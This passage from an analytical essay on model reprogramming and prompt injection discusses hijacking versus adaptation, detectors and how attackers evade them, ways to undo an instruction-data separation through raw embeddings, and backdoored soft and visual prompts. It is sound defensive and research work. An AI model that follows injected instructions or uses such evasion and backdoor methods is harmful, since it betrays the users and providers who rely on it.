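The two lines had become very similar by 2021. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call prefix tuning parallel work and name few differences from WARP: the kinds of task, an extra step that stabilises the training of prefixes, and their own description of the method as adversarial reprogramming. This understates the difference, since prefixes act in every layer. They also relate both methods to older translation systems that read a special token in the input to set the target language or politeness. It is not very surprising that separate groups arrived at similar methods, since training part of the input is an obvious thing to try when you leave a model's weights alone but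 can still compute gradients.

### What prompt injection is

Hijacking a model means making it do a task that whoever is entitled to set its tasks has not allowed. Prompt injection hijacks a language model through text that the model should treat as data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages to a stranger. If the assistant follows that instruction, the sender has hijacked it.

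*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a case of the confused deputy, a computer security problem in which a program uses its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Here, the assistant uses its access to the user's mailbox on behalf of the sender, who has no such access.

Security researchers call the email case indirect injection because the text arrives in material from a third party. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) also describes direct injection, in which a chatbot's user types a message, such as a request to ignore all previous instructions, that overrides what the operator told the chatbot to do.

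Wording alone cannot identify an injection, because many documents contain instructions that the user wants the model to follow. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) points out that if a developer tells a model to follow the steps in a document, those steps carry the developer's authority. If the developer had asked for a summary instead, the same steps would be only data.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines an indirect injection as outside content that is meant to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine. In one test case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user tells it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. In the evidence, the buyer claims that the authorised refund is $1,074.99. This claim contains no command and leaves the agent working on its assigned task,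 but it counts as an injection because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a false reason would be misinformation and not an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

This is broader than hijacking in the strict sense because the agent receives no new task, but the extension matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested five language models without defences and found that false claims about the rules, the available actions or the current facts succeeded more often on average than text that directly stated the attacker's goal.

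### Four criteria and five cases

Four things might separate hijacking from adaptation: the algorithm, the visibility of the change, the harm it does, and the consent of whoever is entitled to set the task. The table compares five cases on these criteria.

| Case | Learned program? | Hidden? | Harmful? | Has the entitled party allowed the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher reprograms a private copy of a model | yes | no | no | yes |
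| A customer reprograms a paid service against its terms | yes | not necessarily | not necessarily | no |
| A pedestrian wears a pattern that helps cars see them | yes | no | no | yes, it is the model's normal task |
| A web page redirects a user's assistant | not necessarily | often | usually | no |
| An authorised user sets a harmful task | not necessarily | no | yes | depends on the provider's rules |

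In 2018 the algorithm did seem to separate adaptation from hijacking. Elsayed and colleagues wrote that reprogramming was very different from transfer learning, because transfer learning lets people change the model's parameters, while an attacker can usually change only the input. That difference no longer set attackers apart once ordinary users also began to keep their models' parameters fixed. The researcher and the customer in the table could run identical code, and the web page's author may need only a sentence of English.

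Visibility doesn't separate adaptation from hijacking either. Most of the 2018 adversarial programs were plainly visible, and there was nobody to deceive with the one hidden inside a photograph. Hiding text is evidence of intent, since people who do it usually expect someone to object, but people can also hijack a model openly.

Harm does not distinguish hijacking from adaptation, because a model can be hijacked harmlessly or used harmfully without being hijacked. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt injection, generates injected tasks that have to hijack a model without being harmful. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) mentions teachers who add odd instructions in white text to an assignment to catch students who paste it into a language model. The teachers mean well and are entitled to set the assignment, but the hidden text changes the task the student gave the model, so this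 is a hijacking, though perhaps a justified one. Conversely, a fraudster who runs a private copy of a model to write scam letters does harm without hijacking the model.

The consent criterion classifies these cases correctly if it means consent to the task, not to every input. In the pedestrian example, Bahng and colleagues suggest that people could wear a visual prompt to make themselves more visible to cars, without access to the car or its vision system. No carmaker has approved the pattern, but people don't need a carmaker's approval to wear a reflective jacket either. The model still does the task its maker chose, and does it better. This isn't strictly reprogramming, because the task stays the same. It is closer to what Bahng and colleagues call "unadversarial examples", learned patterns that improve a model's performance on its original task.

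A different pattern on the same jacket would hijack cars if it made them pull over to clear the road. A pattern that made the wearer invisible to cars would be an attack but not a hijacking, because it would make the model fail at its task without giving it a new one.

By the same test, the 2018 experiments were not hijacking, because Elsayed and colleagues were entitled to set the tasks for their own copies of the networks. But they demonstrated a method that someone else could use for hijacking.

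Paying customers are harder to classify. Tsai and colleagues paid for their queries when they reprogrammed a commercial content-moderation service to detect autism, and their purpose was medical research. Such a use is hijacking if the service's terms forbid it and adaptation if they allow it, even though the service receives the same images either way. Terms can also be vague. For example, a customer might send unaltered scans to the service and fit a classifier to the scores it returns, which changes only how the outputs are interpreted, on the customer's own computer. Whether the provider has any say in this depends on whether its terms cover the purpose of a query or only its content.

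More than one party can have a right to set a model's task. The provider limits how the model may be used, a company that builds a product on it chooses a task within those limits, and a user makes requests within that task. A user who does harm while following the provider's and the company's rules has misused the model but not hijacked it. A user who jailbreaks the model, getting around the provider's safeguards to make it do a task the provider forbids, has hijacked it from the provider.

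Ye and colleagues classify a prompt that gets hate speech past a model's safeguards as prompt injection. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, list jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate attacks. This is clearer because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the email case. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of injections, likewise excludes direct user instructions from indirect injection because those instructions supply the task.

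But consent does not determine who is to blame. Ye and colleagues imagine that company A develops a model, community C shares a prompt, and user B uses the prompt to make the model produce illegal content that harms user D. If B broke A's terms, B hijacked the model. It is still unclear whether A should have prevented this, or whether C shares the responsibility.

### Models with no original task

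An ImageNet classifier comes with a list of labels, so its makers obviously did not intend it to count squares. A general-purpose language model has no such list. Lester and colleagues were already writing in 2021 about a single generalist model that serves many tasks at once, and assistants now accept almost any written request. One could object that nobody can divert such a model, because no task is more its intended use than any other. Ye and colleagues' definition has the same problem. It refers to tasks outside the original training, but it is hard to name a written task that is clearly outside the training of a model that learned to follow instructions.

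A model can get its task from its deployment as well as from its training. A taxi has no destination until a passenger names one, but someone can still hijack it on the way there. Similarly, an assistant has a task once the user asks it to summarise an email. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines prompt injection along these lines. Under its definition, the original task and its constraints determine what counts as a correct result, and an injected instruction neither redefines the user's request nor authorises further actions. An injected instruction to forward messages is therefore still a hijacking, even if the assistant is able to forward messages and would rightly do so if the user asked.

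This answers the objection for models in use, but it still holds for a model that someone has downloaded and not yet used. Such a model has no task to be diverted from, and whoever runs it may choose one, as the researcher in the table did.

The reply also changes what counts as hijacking a provider's model. A company that offers an image classifier for one purpose has, in effect, permitted only that task. The provider of a general assistant permits nearly everything except a list of forbidden uses. Whether a customer is hijacking the assistant therefore depends on whether the task is on that list, not on how unusual it is.

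Users often leave the task vague. Someone who tells an agent to deal with their inbox wants it to act on some of the requests in the emails, but has not said which. According to *The Devil is in the Context*, even a trusted source has authority only within the limits of the user's task and the governing policy. That is sensible, but those limits are unclear when the task is vague.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by having every user request in their benchmark specify what settles the disputed decision. Even so, whether the request settled the decision against the attacker was the hardest part to judge. Two annotators independently checked 111 draft cases and agreed on this 84.7% of the time, compared with 92.8% on whether the attacker controlled the content and had the knowledge to write it, and 98.2% on whether accepting the content would cause the harm. Zhang and colleagues then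 revised or discarded the disputed cases, which an agent at work cannot do. They also note, citing *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), that when an agent has to decide, it may be unable to verify the context that would show who has authority.

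## Whether a provider can allow adaptation and block hijacking

Suppose a provider wants customers to adapt its model but wants nobody to hijack it. A simple argument says that it cannot have both:

1. Adaptation and hijacking reach the model through the same input interface.
2. The same optimisation finds the programs for both.
3. The provider sees inputs and outputs, not purposes.

Therefore, no filter that looks only at content can stop hijacking and spare adaptation.

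A customer who has the provider's permission and one who does not can send queries with identical content. A filter that uses only the content must then treat both customers alike, however much computing power it has. But the contents often differ, and providers know more about a query than its content.

### What a narrow output can block

Interfaces differ in width, meaning how much a user can send and how much information comes back. A provider can narrow either side.

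Suppose someone wants a hosted model to read handwritten digits. If the ten digits are equally common, identifying one takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A service that replies only "yes" or "no" returns at most one bit per query. Whatever the program, the output mapping can turn those two replies into at most two digits, so the service will misread the other eight every time.

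| The service returns | Most bits per query | Highest possible accuracy on ten equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 1 | 20% |
| one of five labels | 2.3 | 50% |
| one of 1,000 labels | 10.0 | 100% |

These are only upper limits, because a program that produces the right labels may be hard to find even when a service has enough labels to represent the answer. The networks reprogrammed in 2018 had 1,000 labels but reached at most 69% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

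A hijacker can get past the ceiling by sending each image several times. Four yes-or-no replies have 16 combinations, enough for ten digits, so the hijacker could write each digit in binary (7 is 0111) and train a separate program for each of the four places. If each program were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right 81% of the time. A service that reports its confidence can also convey more than a yes or no in each reply, because a probability of "yes" rounded to two decimal places can take 101 values, which is up to 6.7 bits.

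Many tasks need only two possible answers. Tsai and colleagues' autism task was one, so a detector of unsafe images with two labels was enough for it. Limiting a model to a few output labels therefore blocks only tasks with many possible answers, and it blocks them for honest users as well as hijackers. This approach offers almost no protection for a language model, which can reply at any length.

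### Who accepts learned prompts in 2026

Restricting inputs does little to prevent hijacking of image models, because an adversarial program is a pattern of pixels, and any interface that accepts images will accept one. Elsayed and colleagues' programs still worked when they were small or nearly invisible. Soft prompts are easier to block because they need an interface that accepts raw embeddings, which a provider can decline to offer.

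The serving program vLLM accepts embeddings only if the operator turns the feature on, and its guide, *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, warns operators to do so only for trusted users. NVIDIA's packaged model server, NIM, has the same feature when it runs on vLLM, according to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*. AWS offers it on Amazon's own chips, as *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* explains. All of these are tools for people who run a model server, and the operator decides who may send embeddings.

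The guides mostly recommend the feature for purposes other than prompt tuning. AWS suggests it for embeddings that another system, such as an image encoder, has already produced. NVIDIA lists caching, and also privacy, because a customer can convert sensitive text into embeddings before sending it. That gives little privacy from the operator, who can recover the text by looking up ordinary token embeddings in the model's table. The operator cannot read a learned soft prompt this way, and a text filter cannot check it.

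A provider can also offer a separate interface for adaptation. On IBM's watsonx.ai platform, a customer supplies example inputs and outputs, and the service learns a soft prompt and attaches it to the customer's later inputs, so the customer never handles an embedding. The provider sees the examples, which usually reveal the task, although a customer could submit misleading ones. This is probably the best practical answer to the claim that adaptation and hijacking must share an interface. However, IBM's *Prompt tuning* marks the feature as deprecated and due for removal. In July 2025, IBM's *Choosing a foundation model to tune* listed only two models for it, flan-t5-xl-3b and granite-13b-instruct-v2, and the platform also offered tuning with LoRA.

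### The 2025 flaw in vLLM

Accepting raw embeddings also created an ordinary software risk. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, published in the US government's vulnerability database on 20 November 2025, describes a flaw in how vLLM loaded user-submitted prompt embeddings. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1.

Embeddings arrive as a file containing a grid of numbers. To save space, the file can use a "sparse" format that lists only the nonzero numbers and their positions. A file could describe a list of ten numbers but give one of them the position five million. The software should reject such a file, but vLLM did not check the positions, and the PyTorch library it relied on had its own check turned off by default. When vLLM expanded the list to full size, it could write the number into memory used for something else, which could crash the server and might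 let the sender run code on it.

The flaw could have given an attacker control of the computer, not just use of the network, so this was not reprogramming. The numbers did not have to be meaningful input for the model, and a soft prompt trained in the usual way would not have triggered the flaw.

NIST records the flaw as patched in version 0.11.1. But GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), a follow-up advisory dated 8 January 2026, called the fix insufficient because it only disabled prompt embeddings by default. Servers that enabled the feature could still crash. Corgea's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164*, a fuller copy of the advisory, describes a further change that checks whether the positions are valid. This check can keep the interface open to legitimate users, whereas the first fix closed it to everyone by default.

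### Searching through queries leaves traces

Adaptation and hijacking largely rely on the same optimisation. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), a paper on detecting hidden backdoors, uses "visual prompting" and "model reprogramming" interchangeably. But someone without the model's weights has to run the optimisation through the service, where the provider can watch it.

The usual method estimates each gradient by sending dozens of copies of an image, each with the program changed slightly at random. Ordinary customers rarely send so many nearly identical images. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed that providers keep a history of queries to detect this kind of search for adversarial examples. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to reprogramming in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*.

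Their detector uses a small network to reduce each query to 256 numbers, which it stores for each account. When a new query arrives, it finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and calculates their average distance from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the provider blocks the account. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs sent in random order.

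They tested it on an attacker who reprograms an ImageNet classifier to grade eye disease or identify skin lesions. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can judge the next one, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. The table gives the number of alarms and their share of this maximum. In the rows marked "surrogate", the attacker first trained the program on a different network, using exact gradients, then refined it with a few queries to the target.

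| New task and target | Program starts from | Queries | Accuracy | Alarms | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | scratch | 43,680 | 79.4% | 805 | 94% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | surrogate | 4,680 | 78.7% | 78 | 85% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet 50 | scratch | 43,680 | 77.5% | 779 | 91% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet 50 | surrogate | 4,680 | 75.9% | 73 | 80% |
| Eye disease, AlexNet | scratch | 110,400 | 77.5% | 1,810 | 84% |
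| Eye disease, AlexNet | surrogate | 14,400 | 80.0% | 208 | 74% |
| Eye disease, ResNet 50 | scratch | 110,400 | 76.6% | 1,794 | 83% |
| Eye disease, ResNet 50 | surrogate | 14,400 | 77.6% | 193 | 68% |

Across all of Zheng and colleagues' settings, the share was 83 to 97% from scratch and 68 to 89% with a surrogate. They conclude that the defence remains effective against surrogates, but the share understates how much a surrogate helps the attacker. The attacker loses an account with each alarm, and in the first pair of rows the surrogate cuts the number of lost accounts from 805 to 78 while accuracy falls by less than a point. Needing 78 accounts may still deter an attacker if each one requires a verified identity or a payment card, but it will not deter one who can open accounts automatically.

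Zheng and colleagues did not test attackers who try to avoid the detector, and they assumed the provider can store every query. The 0.1% false-alarm rate comes from a random mix of photographs, but a real customer may send a thousand X-rays of the same joint, which look far more alike.

### False alarms and better detectors

A provider can catch more attackers by flagging queries that are less alike, but it will then flag more honest customers too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar et al., 2023) proves limits on this trade-off. Suppose each "image" is a single number, and the detector rounds each query to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm when two queries round to the same one. An attacker starts at 7 and adds random changes. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 68% of the altered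 copies still round to 7 and cause an alarm. With a standard deviation of 1, only about 38% do. The provider could round to the nearest ten instead, but then honest queries of 6 and 9 would also cause an alarm.

Hooda and colleagues found the same pattern in two working detectors, using up to a million real images. However, the larger changes that help an attacker evade a detector also make the attacker's gradient estimates cruder.

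In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tried to reduce the false alarms by adding a second test. A detector based on similarity may flag the frames of a surveillance video because they look alike. But an attacker chooses each query based on earlier replies, which leaves a pattern over time in the model's probabilities. Their detector looks for this pattern among similar queries. In their main tests, it found every attack sequence and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones, compared with 42% for earlier detectors. That rate could still produce up to 600 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless sequences.

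They tested it on adversarial examples, not reprogramming. It might work less well on reprogramming, where an attacker can send dozens of random copies between one decision based on earlier replies and the next. Lee and colleagues also point out that attackers can spread their queries over several accounts, which defeats any detector that checks each account separately. A detector that compares all customers' queries avoids this problem, but the provider then has to keep and search everyone's data together.

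None of these detectors distinguishes hijacking from adaptation. A hospital that reprogrammed a service with the provider's permission would send the same kinds of queries as a hijacker, and would lose its accounts just as quickly. The provider could exempt the hospital, but that decision would rely on who owns the account rather than on the content of the queries.

### Searching on a different model

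A user can also avoid most of the traces by doing nearly all of the work outside the service. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* sends each training image to the service once and records the returned probabilities. It then trains a single layer on a freely available image model to imitate those probabilities. Finally, it uses exact gradients to learn a visual prompt for this local copy, without contacting the service again.

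The table shows results on satellite images, with ten classes and 16 training examples per class. BAR is Tsai and colleagues' method, and BlackVIP is a later method that also searches by querying the model. The costs cover training and testing.

| Method | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o cost | Clarifai accuracy | Clarifai cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no training | 59.4% | $14.60 | – | – |
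| BAR | 59.1% | $72.20 | 68.1% | $48.10 |
| BlackVIP | 60.1% | $101.00 | 72.1% | $67.30 |
| One query per image, then local | 87.2% | $0.30 | 83.2% | $0.20 |

The newer method needs only 160 queries, all with different pictures, so a detector that looks for near copies would find little. The two older methods barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy, apparently because the model was not very sensitive to the small changes they depend on. The provider of such a model may not need a detector. But this result comes from one 2024 model on one dataset, so it does not show that reprogramming through queries fails on all large models.

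The local method is hardly hijacking, though, because the service contributes so little. In a test with CLIP as the service, the best local method without queries reached 80.1%, and adding queries raised this to 85.7%. The customer uses the provider's replies to help train another model, which is closer to copying the provider's model than to making it do a new task. A provider may object to that too, and can forbid it in its terms.

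Watching for searches also does not catch attacks that need no search. A person can write a prompt injection in one sentence, and people can use a shared program that works on a service without training it themselves.

### Marking who is speaking

The provider cannot see the purpose behind a piece of text, but it often knows where the text came from. An instruction hierarchy ranks these sources, and the developer trains the model to follow the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gives the usual order as the system message (where the company running the product sets its rules), then the user, then the output of tools such as web searches. If a web page tells an assistant to forward the user's messages, the assistant should ignore the instruction because tool output ranks lowest.

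*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the model's job into stages and says the model can fail at any of them. The model has to find the instructions, work out which ones a higher-ranking source overrides, and then respond accordingly.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, the user asked for something the system message had ruled out. In others, an instruction appeared in a tool's output, such as a product description in a shop's database. On average, models kept to the system message in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, and to the user's request in 69.6% of conflicts with a tool's output. The differences between models were much larger. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in the tool outputs, while Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4% of them.

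The results on topic limits are most relevant to a provider that wants to permit only certain tasks. When the system message limited the assistant's topics or opinions, models kept to the limits in 93.8% of conflicts on average, the highest rate for any kind of rule. But if each attempt had an independent 6.2% chance of success, a user who tried ten times would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since some models almost never break the limits and others often do, so the 47% figure only illustrates why a high score on single attempts can be misleading.

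Some models do not give the system message priority over the user. Of the eight models tested in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and some favoured neither. The conflicts concerned formatting and wording, so the results may not carry over to more serious rules.

A model with a perfect score on a fixed set of tests may still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), instructions placed in images and adjusted to each target hijacked three leading models of mid-2026 in 47 to 85% of attempts, and no simple defence brought the rate close to zero on all three. Opus 4.7, the successor to the model with the perfect score on tool outputs, was hijacked in 47% of attempts.

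### Separate channels for instructions and data

A hierarchy works only if the model can tell the sources apart. *StruQ* (2024) has the application send its instructions and its data separately. A front end combines them in a fixed format, and training teaches the model to obey only the instruction part. In the experiments, this defence resisted a wide range of injections written by people and, less reliably, injections found by optimisation.

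Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, built the distinction between instructions and data into the embeddings. Their method leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by 90 degrees, so the same word has a different embedding depending on its role. To rotate an embedding, the method divides it into pairs of numbers and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a). For example, a token with the embedding (2, 1) gets (−1, 2) when it appears in data. The researchers then trained the models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

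Zverev and colleagues placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scored well if it obeyed the instruction only when it was in the instruction part. Rotating the data's embeddings raised scores by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with the same models using only written markers to separate the parts. The average success rate of injections also fell, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. When the researchers gave the injected text unrotated embeddings, the model obeyed it almost twice as often, so the rotation itself accounts for much of the improvement. They tested models with 7 to 13 billion weights on single exchanges. The method requires the software to know in advance which text is data.

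These defences work only if the provider restricts what users can send. Someone who can send raw embeddings can undo the rotation. For example, if the server turns (a, b) into (−b, a), a sender can submit (1, −2) and the model will receive (2, 1), the instruction form. A similar problem affects the simpler of vLLM's two interfaces for embeddings. The caller has to supply the whole conversation, including the system message and the markers that show who is speaking, so anyone who can use the interface can write the system message. A provider therefore cannot accept raw embeddings from strangers and also rely on marks in the input to show what those strangers are allowed to do.

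Even perfect marking would show only where each input came from. That is enough to stop a web page from redirecting a user's assistant, but not to stop a customer from reprogramming a service against its terms, since every query comes from that customer. An image classifier also has no separate channel for instructions.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Filters can also fail even when permitted and forbidden inputs differ. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models, no filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model.

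The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of step-by-step computation to solve. The attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle, then encodes the puzzle in the random word choices of a harmless-looking prompt. The model has enough time to recover the request and follow it, but the filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. A filter as powerful as the model would also solve the puzzle, but running it would take a lot of computation, and the provider would then need a reason to trust the filter.

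Ball and colleagues conclude that nobody can make AI safe with filters that lack access to a model's internals, which goes further than the theorem. As they acknowledge, they constructed a model that solves hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds, and the result does not show that any model in use behaves this way. The theorem also assumes that such puzzles cannot be solved much faster than intended. It is a good reason not to promise that a filter that uses little compute will catch everything, but it does not show that such filters are useless in practice.

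### Contracts and permissions

A provider can learn a customer's purpose by requiring customers to identify themselves and describe their task. It can specify in its contract which tasks it permits, and close the accounts of people who lie. Two customers who send identical queries can then have different rights. These rules would have separated Tsai and colleagues' medical research from the captcha-solving that Elsayed and colleagues feared, which no filter on the images could do reliably.

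Contracts deter violations through the threat of a lost account or a lawsuit, but they can't physically prevent them. The provider therefore needs a way to discover violations, and query histories can supply evidence. Contracts also don't bind a stranger who puts an instruction in an email, because the stranger hasn't agreed to them. Marked channels are the better remedy against such instructions.

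An operator can also restrict what an agent can do through its tools. An assistant that summarises email, for example, does not need permission to send it. If an email hijacks the assistant, the summary may be wrong, but the assistant cannot send the user's messages to anyone. This restriction works even when nobody notices the attack. But a hijacked assistant with permission to email anyone can still send messages to the wrong person.

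### What survives, and what the remedies cost

The argument holds for filters that see only the content of a query, when that content could serve either a permitted or a forbidden task. But providers can use the identity of the account, the source of each text and the customer's stated purpose. They can also narrow the interface or make searching harder, although these measures affect all users in the same way.

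Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, propose testing whether an AI system does what it should when nobody is attacking it, and whether it avoids doing what it should not when under attack. A service that refuses every query would pass the second test but fail the first. The remedies above also reduce a service's performance on the first test.

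| Remedy | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|
| Returning only a label | Confidence scores, and the more accurate output mappings that need them |
| Refusing raw embeddings | Their own soft prompts, and embeddings prepared by other systems |
| Learning prompts on the provider's side | Privacy of their training examples, and control over the method |
| Watching query histories | Privacy of past queries, and sometimes an account after a false alarm |
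| Ranking sources and marking data | Help with documents whose instructions they want the model to follow |
| Checking identities and purposes | Time, anonymity, and freedom to try a task nobody has approved |
| Limiting an agent's permissions | Automatic completion of tasks that need the missing permission |

These restrictions hurt some users more than others. A surveillance company is more likely than most to trigger a detector of similar images. A large hospital can negotiate a contract that exempts its account, but a student with an unusual dataset and 20 dollars probably cannot. If a good open model exists, the student can download it and reprogram it without asking anyone. The restrictions do the most harm when the only suitable model is available only through a provider's service.

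## Learned prompts as a source of risk and as a defence

People who lack the data or skill to train a prompt can download one, buy one, or send their examples to a service that trains one for them. They then store, share and trust the prompt much as they would software. The prompt affects how the model processes every later input, but hardly anyone can tell what it does by looking at it.

### Why learned prompts are hard to inspect

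A reviewer cannot read a soft prompt the way they can read a program's source code. The tokens nearest to WARP's prompts and to the T5 prompts of Lester and colleagues made no sense when read in order. A soft prompt can also lie very far from the embedding of every word. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) summed the absolute values of the entries in each embedding and found an average of 34 for tokens in a Llama model's vocabulary and 4,332 for the learned embeddings.

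A soft prompt that translates into readable text may be more dangerous than one that translates into gibberish. Each token is the nearest one to a region of points, so infinitely many soft prompts translate into the same sentence. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt translates into a description of a fair ranking but puts members of a minority group lower, and customers who test it on a few applicants from outside that group notice nothing. A prompt disguised this way loses less of its accuracy on larger models, about 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% on the largest.

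Having the model describe a soft prompt works better than looking up words. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, run the model on a soft prompt and copy the numbers it computes at one internal layer. They insert these numbers into a second run, where the model is completing a list of task descriptions. The model often continues the list with a description of the prompt's task. For a prompt trained on news, one result was a question about the article's topic followed by "technology, business, sports, world".

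They also used the method to look for biases in prompts. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, some words happen to appear more often with one answer. When such words appeared in the model's description of a prompt, the prompt usually made the model give that answer too often. If "follows" is right for 65% of the pairs containing "outside" and the model chooses it for 70%, the bias is 5 percentage points. Prompts whose descriptions lacked these words showed no bias on average.

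This kind of audit is still unreliable. Kongsomjit and colleagues found that the method's results depend heavily on which of 1,024 combinations of two layers is used, and that it recovered no class names on their own collection of tasks. Their trained translator recovered 80% of them. But its training examples paired each soft prompt with a description of its main task, so nothing in them would teach it to report a hidden rule that applies only when a rare word appears.

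### Hidden triggers in prompts from strangers

A hidden rule of this kind is called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word or a small pattern of pixels, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PPT*, put backdoors into soft prompts by training the prompts on data in which some examples contained the trigger and carried the attacker's label. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, did the same with the 30-pixel border that Bahng and colleagues used as a visual prompt. In both cases the backdoor is in the prompt, not in the victim's copy of the model.

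The last column of the table gives the percentage of inputs with the trigger that received the attacker's label.

| Prompt | Model | Task | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, poisoned prompt | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | BERT | spotting spam (Enron) | 98.70 | 98.68 | 100 |
| Soft | RoBERTa | film reviews (SST-2) | 93.11 | 92.08 | 100 |
| Soft | T5 | matching questions and answers (QNLI) | 92.53 | 81.36 | 100 |
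| Visual | ResNet-50 | small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 54.99 | 54.75 | 99.94 |
| Visual | CLIP | satellite images (EuroSAT) | 96.91 | 96.46 | 99.94 |

Du and colleagues' triggers worked more than 99% of the time in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. An accuracy test would rarely expose them. On the 6,000 test emails of the Enron task, the poisoned prompt made about one more mistake than the clean one, while a spammer who knew the trigger could get any message through. T5 lost accuracy on two tasks about pairs of sentences, but a buyer would notice only by comparing the poisoned prompt with a clean one. Hard prompts are vulnerable too. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack called PoisonPrompt that succeeded more than 90% of the time with both hard and soft prompts, on six datasets and three language models.

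Visual backdoors can become less effective when the trigger is far from the prompt, because both share one image. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked every time in the corner, where it overlapped the prompt's border, but only 17.76% of the time when it was 54 pixels from that border. Designing the trigger and the prompt together largely removed this weakness, though less fully on ResNet-50 than on the other models.

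Huang and colleagues then tried seven defences. The most accurate was a small network that took only the prompt as input and distinguished clean prompts from poisoned ones without error. It needed about 60 example prompts for training, and, as they point out, a customer able to produce those would not need to buy a prompt. But a site that hosts thousands of prompts could train such a detector. It is less certain that the detector would catch other attacks, since all the poisoned prompts in the experiment were made with the same method, using triggers of different sizes and positions.

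Another defence, STRIP, checks each image for a trigger by altering the image repeatedly and seeing whether the model's answer stays unusually constant. It missed at most 1.35% of the triggered images, but with a weaker trigger, which worked 61.56% of the time, it missed 87.20% of the triggered images. A network that cleans every image before use cut the trigger's success rate to under 5%, but it lowered CLIP's accuracy from 92.66% to 40.65%.

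Users who train their own prompts avoid poisoned prompts but can still be attacked through a poisoned model. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) put the backdoor in the base model and left the victim to learn a clean visual prompt for it. The attacker alternates between learning a prompt as the victim probably would and adjusting the model so that the trigger works with that prompt. The backdoor activates only when a learned prompt and the trigger occur together, so it is difficult to find by testing the model alone. The attack succeeded 98.66% of the time with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and most of the poisoned models got past six defences. The attacker needs data similar to the victim's. *LMSanitator* (2023) considers an attacker without such data, who publishes a poisoned language model in the hope that someone will tune prompts on it for a spam filter.

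A poisoned prompt is an unusual kind of hijacking because the victim installs it willingly for the advertised task, without having agreed to the hidden rule.

### What a prompt reveals about its training data

A prompt can also harm the person who made it. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*, found that a visual prompt reveals quite a lot about its training images, even though it has only 69,840 numbers, less than a thousandth as many as the vision transformer it might adapt.

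The first attack was designed to infer general properties of a prompt's training set, such as whether 30% or 70% of the people in it were men. The attacker trains many prompts on similar photographs with known proportions, then trains an image classifier to predict the proportion from the prompt, treated as an image. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the classifier was right 93 to 99.75% of the time, depending on the model. With five possible proportions, it was right 90.25% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The attack also distinguished prompts trained on 500 images from those trained on 2,000 with 100% accuracy. The main tests used 2,000 of the attacker's own prompts, but 400 worked nearly as well.

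A company may not want outsiders to learn that its data contain few members of some group, but an auditor might be interested in a method that reveals this.

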